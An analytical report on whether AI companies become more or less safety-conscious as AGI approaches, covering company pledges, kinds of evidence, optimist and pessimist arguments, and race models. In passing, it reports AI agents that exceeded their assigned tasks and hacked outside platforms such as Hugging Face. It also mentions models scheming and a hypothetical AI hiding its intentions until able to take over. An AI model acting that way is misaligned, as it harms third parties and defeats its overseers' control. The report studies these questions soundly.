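# Do AI Companies Become More Safety-Conscious as Artificial General Intelligence Approaches?

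## What is the expectation, and what would count as evidence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Many of their leaders and employees believe that AGI could do enormous harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control.

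People who hold both beliefs disagree about how the companies will behave as AGI gets close. The growing-caution expectation is that they will become more careful, because the danger will be harder to ignore. The eroding-caution expectation is that they will become less careful, because the prize will be larger and their rivals will be close behind. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that all AI companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI starts to feel powerful. He added that events would show whether he was right. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued the opposite in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought even a company that sincerely wanted to be responsible faced competitors who could cut corners to catch up, and that this pushed everyone to go faster.

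Both forecasts concern frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), as summarised by The National Law Review, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. A fixed threshold suits a statute, but the looser definition works better for studying how behaviour changes over several years, because a model that led the field in 2023 would not lead it now.

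In this report, a company is safety-conscious if it is willing to give up money, time or competitive position to reduce the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. The California law provides a rough guide to what counts as "serious": more than 50 people killed or badly injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Public statements of concern are not enough if the company changes nothing, but a company that holds back a profitable product to reduce that risk qualifies even if its chief executive says little.

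### OpenAI's promise and one employee's disappointment

OpenAI promised growing caution in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a statement it published in February 2023, about three months after it launched ChatGPT. It wrote that as its systems got closer to AGI, it was becoming "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models", and it accepted that this would mean more caution than many users would like. It noted that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but said it would operate as if they were existential, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. It also said it would significantly alter its practice of releasing successively stronger models and learning from how people used them if the harms of release came to outweigh the benefits.

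That December, the company repeated the idea in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets limits on developing and releasing a model based on its dangerous abilities. OpenAI (2023) wrote that as its systems neared AGI, it was becoming "even more careful", especially about catastrophic risk. Both statements are in the present tense and describe a change already under way, so 2023 is a fair baseline for judging what came after. In an interview in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman, the company's chief executive, put the promise more strictly. He said OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it and that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend.

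Some people joined OpenAI because of this expectation. Daniel Kokotajlo joined as a governance researcher in 2022, according to Time, and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing put about $2 million of his shares at risk. He told Vox, as reported by The Decoder, that he had joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would "behave more responsibly as they got closer to achieving AGI", but that it slowly became clear to him and many colleagues that this would not happen.

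His statement shows that at least one insider expected the company to grow more cautious as AGI approached, and dropped that expectation after working there. It is weaker evidence that the expectation was false. Confidentiality agreements he had signed on joining still limited what he could disclose, so the public learned his conclusion but not most of the decisions it was based on. The conclusion was also partly a forecast. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes his page on the forum LessWrong, where he wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". That time had not come in spring 2024, so he was extrapolating from a trend.

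### Four kinds of evidence

Published statements do little to distinguish a company that has become more careful from one that has only learned to sound careful. Scholars of international relations have long faced a similar problem with governments, and they look for costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, financially or in reputation if it failed to follow through. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the report, a company can send such a signal by making a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break, spending money at the start that it can't recover, or taking on costs that fall due later. It can also pay up front for something that may earn the money back, such as models that are easier to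 interpret. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for a related question, how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it signals.

By that standard, statements are the weakest evidence. Interviews, essays and open letters require little sacrifice, and a warning that one's own product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Statements can still set a standard for judging the speaker later, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they are stronger evidence when they go against the speaker's interest.

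Written rules are harder to fake because outsiders can compare them with what the company does. OpenAI's December 2023 framework allowed the company to release a model only if its risk rating was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. But a company that writes its own rules also applies them and may rewrite them. OpenAI called the framework a living document and its risk thresholds speculative.

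Another kind of evidence is how a company allocates its staff, money, and computing power. A company cannot give the same chips to two teams at once, so its allocations are better evidence of its priorities than its policy documents are. But outsiders seldom see the accounts, and often have only a pledge to go on. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team got about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*.

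The strongest evidence is a company accepting a loss for the sake of safety, by delaying a product, halting a training run or turning down a sale. The company bears that loss whether or not anyone believes its reasons. The reasons still matter, since a model may instead come out late because it was not ready or because chips were short. A delay of a few weeks also hurts a company with a comfortable lead less than one trying to catch up.

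A costly action should also be judged alongside whatever else the company is doing at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the late summer of 2026 while they investigated tests in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. The same article reported that OpenAI had begun training a new model on August 28, significantly more powerful than Astra, its strongest public model. The pause and the new run may be compatible if the investigation had produced better safeguards before the run began. But someone who knew only about the pause would see the company differently from someone who knew only about the new model.

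The ranking also applies to critics. A departing employee's complaint is a statement, and its weight depends on what the person could see and what they risked by speaking. Kokotajlo risked a large sum to remain free to make his complaint, so it carries more weight than an anonymous one would, but less than a leaked budget would.

### More effort, a larger share, or enough?

Suppose a company spends $100 million of its $1 billion annual budget on safety, and a few years later spends $200 million out of $10 billion. The company can truthfully say that it has doubled its safety spending, while a critic can point out that safety's share of the budget has fallen from 10% to 2%. People who argue about whether AI companies are getting more careful are quite often disagreeing about which of these measures to use, without noticing it.

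We can't tell from either number whether $200 million is enough. If the earlier model could at worst help to write a misleading article, and the later one can break into computer networks unaided, the work needed to make it safe may have grown fiftyfold, or hardly at all if researchers have since found a cheap and reliable method. A falling share is only a warning sign, partly because some safety work does not scale with the size of a model. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, may cost about the same after a $1 billion training run as after a $100 million one.

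Safety effort can therefore be judged by its absolute level, its share of all effort, or whether it keeps pace with the danger. OpenAI committed itself to something close to the last of these in February 2023, when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. This is a more demanding test than becoming "increasingly cautious", because it concerns results and not intentions. It is also nearly impossible to measure, because there is no unit of safety progress and safety is hard to separate from capability. In the same passage, OpenAI called treating the two separately a false dichotomy. Its own example supports this. It cited the step from the first version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as progress towards better-aligned models, but the training that made those systems follow instructions also made them commercially successful. That work could be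 classified as either safety or capability, so any published figure for safety's share depends on a classification the company controls.

Outsiders therefore rely on two poor substitutes for measurement when making the comparison with danger. One is the judgement of people who can see the systems. The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* summarises a September 2026 essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling at top speed for much longer. At the time, OpenAI was describing Astra as its most aligned model yet. Both claims can be true, because a model can behave better than the one before it and still leave less margin for error if its abilities have grown faster than its reliability.

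The other substitute is the record of safety incidents. Around the time of the essay, OpenAI confirmed a third case in which its AI agents had hacked an outside platform, this time a German-language wiki. Such an incident is decent evidence that the safeguards were inadequate for the model, but much weaker evidence that the company had become careless, because the same care applied to a stronger model would produce the same result.

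The distinction matters for scoring the forecasts. Sutskever predicted a change of attitude, and a rise in the absolute level of safety effort would largely vindicate him. It would not refute Adler's worry, because companies could all be spending more on safety than ever and still be moving too fast.

### How near is near, and which companies?

Both expectations are about what happens as AGI approaches, but people in the industry do not agree on what AGI is, let alone how far off it is. OpenAI has used two definitions. In February 2023 it wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans". Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) gives OpenAI's other definition as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Sutskever complained to Patel that the term demands too much. He said a human being would not qualify, because people lack a huge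 amount of knowledge and have to keep learning.

Estimates of how close AGI is have varied just as widely. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) points out that Huang was claiming little. Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start and run a company worth more than $1 billion, and Huang said the company did not have to last. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived*, in The Hans India, reports that Elon Musk expected AGI within two years, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in five to eight, and only with major scientific breakthroughs. In August Altman said that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026. His head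 of research, Mark Chen, said the company was about 80% of the way there, though Infobae noted that no scale exists for measuring this. A few weeks later Altman told Fortune that worrying about exactly where the line falls distracts from how capable the models already are.

This vagueness makes the expectation of growing caution hard to test, because its defenders can answer every lapse by saying that AGI is not close yet and that the companies will become more careful when it is. The companies also have a financial stake in the definition. Jacobs notes that contracts at OpenAI and Microsoft have depended on whether AGI has been achieved. It seems better to look at whether caution has grown as models have moved closer to AGI, without trying to settle when AGI arrives. On any of these definitions, the models of late 2026 are much nearer to AGI than those of February 2023, so if caution grows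 with nearness, some of the growth should be visible by now. If none is, that counts against the expectation, though it would not rule out companies becoming more cautious very late.

Greater caution at one company does not necessarily make the industry more cautious. In September 2026 Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with several other labs, but that some might not agree to do so, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Meanwhile, investors were funding new entrants. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* lists $650 million for Recursive Superintelligence and $50 million for Inherent, both of which are pursuing AI that improves itself, one of the developments Pachocki's essay warned about. If a careful company slows down and a less careful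 one overtakes it, the less careful company will have the most dangerous models, even though the first has become more cautious. Staff moves can also mislead. When a worried researcher leaves one developer for another, the first loses some of its caution and the second gains it, but the industry as a whole may be no more or less careful than before.

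## Why might companies become more careful as AGI gets nearer?

Companies might become more careful for four independent reasons. People may take the danger seriously once they can see it. A leading company may be saving its caution for when it will do the most good. Executives may fear for themselves and their businesses. Finally, one careful company may lead its rivals to become more careful too.

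### Visible danger persuades

Sutskever's prediction that companies will become paranoid once AI starts to feel powerful rests on a simple idea, that people react to dangers they can see. Rohin Shah set out a fuller version in August 2019, when he was a PhD student working on AI safety at Berkeley. His reasoning in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* runs roughly like this:

1. AI improves gradually, so AI systems will fail in small ways before any of them can fail catastrophically.
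2. Developers will notice the small failures.
3. They will fix the underlying problem, and won't just patch the symptom and release the system again.
4. So by the time AI could cause a catastrophe, developers will have learned how to prevent one.

Rohin Shah estimated, very roughly, a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if the people then campaigning about long-term risks did nothing more. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Asya Bergal (2019) called that figure unusually high. Shah's confidence came mostly from expecting gradual progress. He said that if AI went from below human level to 10,000 times human level in a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more.

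He knew that many people would dispute the claim that developers fix causes rather than symptoms, and he defended it with the example of fairness. After someone noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly, a great deal of research into fairness followed. He added that developers had kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and that they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. This example only partly supports the expectation that companies will become more careful, because the problem attracted more research but did not slow deployment. Continuing to deploy may be fine when the harm is a biased loan decision, but much less so when the next failure could be irreversible.

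Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that pessimists tend to underestimate how people will react. He used "sleepwalk bias" for the error of predicting a disaster as if the people it threatens would do nothing about it. His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a revolution, and the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, which could have done great damage in 2000 if people had not worked hard to fix it. Schubert thought people make this error because extending a trend takes less effort than working out how people will respond to it, and because those who mean to give a warning ("this will happen unless we act") often phrase it as a prediction. Kokotajlo's forecast about OpenAI, which extended a trend, is open to this criticism.

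Schubert offered the bias as one consideration among several, and he accepted that people do sleepwalk into disasters they can't see in time or can't act on. The Y2K bug was an unusually easy case because it had a fixed date and a company didn't lose its market by repairing its computers early. Overfishing is a less comforting comparison. Fishing fleets could see the stocks falling but kept fishing, because a boat that stayed in port left the fish for the others.

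There is now some direct evidence that visible danger changes the minds of AI company leaders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI experiment went beyond their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and said that the industry might have to pace AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the last few months had convinced him that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of their models' abilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for the change, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* identifies as AI's growing part in building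 its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei had already been moving in this direction. A year earlier, he told Big Technology (2025) that as powerful AI came closer, he wanted to talk about its opportunities and dangers "more forcefully, more publicly". Public statements like these are the weakest kind of evidence, but they changed in the direction Shah and Schubert would expect, and at about the right time.

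Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, had already responded to this argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argued that nobody wants to look panicky about something that may not be an emergency, so each person stays calm and checks the others, who are also staying calm.

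A fire alarm lets people leave a building without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. It does this even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have many warning signs but no equivalent of the alarm. Any sign short of a working AGI would be arguable, so anyone who preferred to wait for a clearer one could do so until AGI arrived. He also doubted that organisations change character under pressure, and argued that people should expect one that has mishandled an obvious problem to mishandle the next one too.

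He was right that the signs would remain arguable, but he seems to have been too pessimistic about embarrassment. By September 2026, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, so an executive who worries aloud is no longer unusual. Alberto also wrote that the summer's hacks might show that the technology is uncontrollable or only that the industry is negligent, and that people read Amodei's essay as anything from marketing before a share sale to a proposal far too weak for the danger. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

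Yudkowsky's essay also contains a qualification that matters for AI companies. He noted that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. In 1942, three months before he built the first reactor, Fermi knew it was coming, while most other people still thought it was decades off. The staff of a frontier developer are in Fermi's position, because they see the newest models first. So the fire-alarm reply is fairly weak as a claim about what those staff will notice, but stronger as a claim about whether rival companies, governments and the public will agree on what they are seeing in time to act together.

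Shah's later views show that the signs can be open to dispute even for an expert. By December 2025 he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had looked into the details of most reported cases of AI models scheming, and that they did not much resemble what he feared, a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. Some looked more like a model playing an evil AI from science fiction. He may well have been right about those cases, though he was speaking before the hacks of 2026. Visible failures may not always persuade developers, because even well-informed developers can reasonably decide that a particular failure isn't the important kind.

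He still expected to see many of the problems in advance. He also conceded that an AI that knew when it had become strong enough to take over might behave well until then. In that case, no one would see a smaller version of the most important failure beforehand, and methods that researchers had tested only on weaker models would have to work on the stronger one the first time.

Even a company persuaded by the evidence may be slow to change. Shah told Robert Wiblin on the podcast that Google's Gemini model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it speaks, and that a safety change can interfere with any of the others. He said the company cares about safety but can make only a few such changes at a time, so outsiders would do better to think of it as "apathetic". It can adjust the filters around a model faster than the model itself, so its first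 response to an incident would probably be a quick patch, however worried the staff are.

### Caution is worth more late

A company could also be in a hurry now because it plans to be careful later. The blogger Scott Alexander reconstructed this reasoning in 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response to the OpenAI statement that promised growing caution. He had not asked anyone at OpenAI and was guessing from debates he had heard, so the company's leaders may never have held the argument in quite this form:

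1. Safety researchers learn more from AI that is nearly dangerous than from weaker AI.
2. A company in the lead can slow down by the length of its lead without letting a rival set the pace, but it can only do so once.
3. So it should keep its lead until just before dangerous systems arrive, and spend it on safety then.

In Alexander's example, "the good people" are two years ahead of "the bad people". If they slow down now, safety researchers get two extra years to study how to stop a chatbot saying bad words. If they wait five or ten years to slow down, researchers get the same two years to study how to stop an AGI inventing superweapons, which is far more useful. So the good people should go at full speed for now. On this view, a company's haste today is not evidence that it will be careless later, though companies that want to move fast have an interest in accepting this view.

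Alexander described two further arguments for going fast early. The first is that if researchers find all the efficient methods now, further progress will depend on building ever larger computers, which is slow and hard to hide, so AI will take longer to go from slightly smarter than people to vastly smarter. The second is that at some point an AI will do something frightening enough to provoke a serious response, and it would be better for this to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before.

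Alexander was sceptical of all of it. He asked his readers to imagine ExxonMobil announcing that it would do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. Readers might welcome the statement but still wonder whether there would ever be one obvious moment when the threat became real, and whether a company that makes its money from oil would admit that the moment had come. Alexander granted that OpenAI's version was more believable, because every extra half degree of warming does harm, whereas AI may be fairly harmless up to some point and dangerous after it.

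Alexander's main practical objection was that leads do not last. DeepMind thought it was building one, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, and within months of its GPT models at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Meanwhile, the effort to get ahead had brought the danger closer. Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted, but even a quarter of that loss would be three years, more than the two-year lead was supposed to provide.

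As a rough rule, saving a month of lead makes sense only if the chance of still having it later, multiplied by how many times more a late month is worth than an early one, exceeds one. If a late month is worth three times as much but the lead has only a one in four chance of surviving, the product is 0.75, and the company should slow down now. Alexander also doubted that late months are worth more. The alignment researchers he spoke to said they already had plenty of work to do on existing models. In 2026, Amodei similarly called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", The Indian Express reported, and treated this as a reason to slow down before stronger ones arrive.

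The leads of late 2026 are much shorter than two years. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his November 2026 essay that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six to 12 months. He also believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. No American company could get that much time from its own lead. The argument may work somewhat better for a country than for a company, because American developers could slow down together and use their joint lead over China. Amodei proposes something close to this, along with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China to extend the lead.

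Even a company with a secure lead would have to choose to use it for safety work instead of releasing lucrative products. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, makes a related promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander called this a great start, but asked who would decide whether the odds were better than even, what counted as AGI, and which projects were safety-conscious. He wanted OpenAI to settle these questions in advance, so that it could not change the criteria later, when it would have more to lose.

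### Executives share the risk

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the executives who built the AI and their families, and they know this. So the more likely a catastrophe becomes, the more careful they should be, if only out of self-interest. Shah made this argument in 2019, when an interviewer asked him whether competition would push developers to ignore safety failures. He rejected the usual comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat works because it hurts the other side, whereas with an AI catastrophe, he said, "that affects you too". He was somewhat worried about a race in which the United States and China each believed that the first to reach AGI would win everything. Even then, he expected both to hold back because extinction is worse than coming second, and he doubted that the race had a finish line.

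The risk of smaller disasters gives companies a commercial reason to be careful. If a company's agents break into another firm's systems, the victim can sue, customers may leave, and legislators may write stricter rules for the whole industry. These consequences come quickly and fall on the company responsible, which is a good reason to expect AI developers to work hard on ordinary reliability, as makers of cars and medicines do.

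However, executives would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, and would collect a large part of the gains from winning the race. Suppose that skipping six months of testing adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. That is an expected loss of about 80 million lives, but it adds only one percentage point to the chief executive's own risk of death, which some mountaineers accept to reach a summit. If he also believes that a less careful rival would build the same system anyway, he has little reason to think that holding back would improve his own chance of survival.

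Liability has a similar gap, because a court cannot take more from a company than the company is worth. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra. Amodei opposes any weakening of liability law but does not think it is enough to ensure safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because "the incentives do not line up".

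Amodei has been blunter about the commercial incentives. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Glenn Lockwood, he wrote that companies can make some money by learning to steer AI models, but that the race will make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the risks from AI that acts on its own. He saw legislation as the only solution. Quartz reported that the same essay called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Amodei has strong selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but he does not expect such reasons to be enough. Legislation could also serve his interests, though. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that rules aimed only at frontier developers would let the current leaders write them and shut newcomers out.

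### A careful company can draw others after it

Anthropic's founders thought a company could show that careful development is good for business, and that rivals would then copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. Amodei calls this a race to the top and says the aim is "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". This works only if recruits or buyers care about safety and can tell which company is safer, and if rivals respond with real improvements.

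Amodei says he has seen this happen in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, fits this pattern. The company pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards, partly to press competitors to make similar promises. By 2024, TIME reported, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published similar policies.

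A newer case is the embedded evaluator, an outside inspector who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Alberto reports that OpenAI announced the same soon after Amodei's essay appeared. This is a very clear example of one company following another. But Mowshowitz, who praised both promises, wrote two months later that neither had fully held up in practice. The companies were letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, in order to protect trade secrets.

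Mowshowitz also thinks the strategy does harm. To set an example that rivals will notice, Anthropic has to build models as strong as theirs, which pushes those rivals to go faster. The extra speed might be worth it if the "top" that everyone is racing towards were safe enough, but he considers that top "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company could set the same example from second place. Anthropic's early history gives his view some support. In 2022 it held back its first Claude model to avoid starting a race, and OpenAI started one about three months later with ChatGPT. Nobody copied Anthropic's restraint, probably because there was so much money in releasing models.

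Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects this to be the usual result. He writes that any emerging technology "bends toward money", and that only regulation changes which uses are profitable. He doubts that AI companies should police themselves, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower pace. Amodei partly agrees, and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

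Outsiders also have to be able to tell a safe company from one that advertises well. Shah, who has little faith in companies' promises about their future conduct, suggested in his 80,000 Hours interview that a respected scorecard might help. His favourite was AI Lab Watch, run by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who read the companies' safety documents line by line. Shah said that if companies came to accept such a scorecard as fair, they might compete for higher scores. He was not sure that AI Lab Watch was having any effect yet.

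### What should be visible if the arguments are right

If seeing danger makes companies more careful, their caution should jump soon after incidents, most of all at the companies whose own models misbehaved. It should also last after news coverage fades, and the fixes should address the causes. If Yudkowsky is right, people will argue about what each incident meant, and the company will patch the problem and carry on.

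The saved-lead argument is hard to test, because a company that is saving its lead so it can slow down later behaves for years just like one that will never slow down. But the argument does predict that the leader should slow more than the companies behind it, and by an amount that depends on how far ahead it is. A company that sincerely planned to slow down would also have good reason to write down beforehand what would trigger the slowdown. If Altman's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 was even roughly right, the late period has begun, and a leader that still plans to slow down later is running out of time to do it.

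Self-interest should make companies guard most carefully against harms that lead to lawsuits and cancelled contracts, and less carefully against unlikely catastrophes. They would probably be less careful with models that only their own staff use, since no customers would complain. A new law that makes harm more expensive for them should make them more careful.

If companies are in a race to the top on safety, then after one adopts a practice, its rivals should adopt a similarly strict version within months, without a law requiring them to. If the copies are consistently weaker, or if companies copy only the easy practices, then they are competing to look safe. The same pressure could also work in reverse, with rivals relaxing their rules soon after the first company relaxes its own.

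## Why might they become less careful?

Adler feared that rivals who cut corners would make even a responsible company hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already turned this worry into a short mathematical model, which economists were still building on in 2026.

### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this probability.

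Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams, and suppose both know that one of them leads by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it has to work out when the follower would try to overtake:

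1. If the follower lets the leader win at safety s, it expects (1 − e)s, because the AI is safe with probability s and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e.
2. To overtake, the follower must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Its own safety has to be just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly what it expects to gain.
3. Overtaking therefore pays if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

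In the formula given by Armstrong and his co-authors, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1.

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses s = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it tried s = 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and a 20% chance of success looks better to the follower than watching a hated rival succeed. Halving the lead to 0.15 raises the chance of disaster to 85%. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead:

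| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

The leader wins in every row of this table and the follower never builds the AI, but the follower's willingness to cut corners is enough to make the leader cut them too.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. To average over many possible races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. With e = 1 and µ = 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five. A larger µ always lowers the risk, because differences in talent and resources then matter more than what a team could gain by skipping precautions.

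Their more surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation, and here it chooses full precautions. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When enmity and µ are both low, however, teams can be safer knowing everything than knowing only their own capability. Extra teams also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

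### What changes as AGI gets nearer

The model describes a single race with no early or late stage, so it predicts that companies will become less careful only if leads shrink, enmity grows or the number of rivals increases as AGI approaches.

The lead, Δ, is tricky to measure because it depends on how long full precautions would take. Going from no precautions to complete precautions lowers the score by exactly one unit, so Δ is the lead in months divided by the number of months that full precautions would take. A three-month lead counts as 0.3 if full precautions take ten months, and as 0.15 if they take twenty. More capable systems probably need longer testing and stronger safeguards, so a leader could become less careful even if its lead in months stayed the same. Better safety research would have the opposite effect. If leading American developers are usually only a few months apart,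 as Amodei says, Δ is well below 1 unless full precautions are very quick.

Enmity should rise if companies come to believe that whoever builds the first AGI will dominate the market, and fall if the losers expect a share of the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study an agreement in which developers promise in advance to share very large profits. Before OpenAI promised growing caution, it had already expressed concern in its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that the late stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

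The experimental evidence is limited, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests that companies trying to catch up need watching at least as closely as the leader, though volunteers in a game risk far less than a company's board does.

The 2013 model also leaves out courts, regulators and customers. Its teams choose only once, so they can't watch each other and respond. The paper recommends agreements between teams, but the model doesn't include any. Later models add some of these features. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts for many rounds, and teams that skip precautions move faster but risk a setback of their own, which becomes more likely the more often they skip them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*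 (2020) adds the chance that customers discover the skipped precautions and refuse to buy, so caution can help sales.

These penalties have to be large. With the payoffs used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two developers who are always safe earn 59 each, while one who is always unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it escapes a setback. Safe development by both is therefore stable only if the chance of a setback is above about 51%. Between 51% and 92%, the two can settle into either safe or unsafe development, and above 92% only safe development is stable. Other payoffs would give other thresholds, but the reason these are high applies generally. An unsafe developer gains so much by winning that even a one in three chance of losing everything doesn't deter it.

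### When rivals can hold back together

Drug companies also race to reach the market first, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, attributed this to regulation, liability and customers, which together set a minimum level of safety. They thought this minimum was lower for AI because buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and regulators know less about the technology than the companies do.

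They also worked out when a company has reason to be careful without a strong floor. Suppose two companies each gain 6 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gains 8 and the careful one gets nothing. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does. Now suppose customers leave a careless company when a careful one is available, cutting its gain from 8 to 5. If p is the chance that the other company will be careful, a company does better on average by being careful when 6p > 5p + 2(1 − p), or when p is above two-thirds. If both companies also come to see carelessness by both as more dangerous, so that the 2 falls to 1, p only has to be above one-half.

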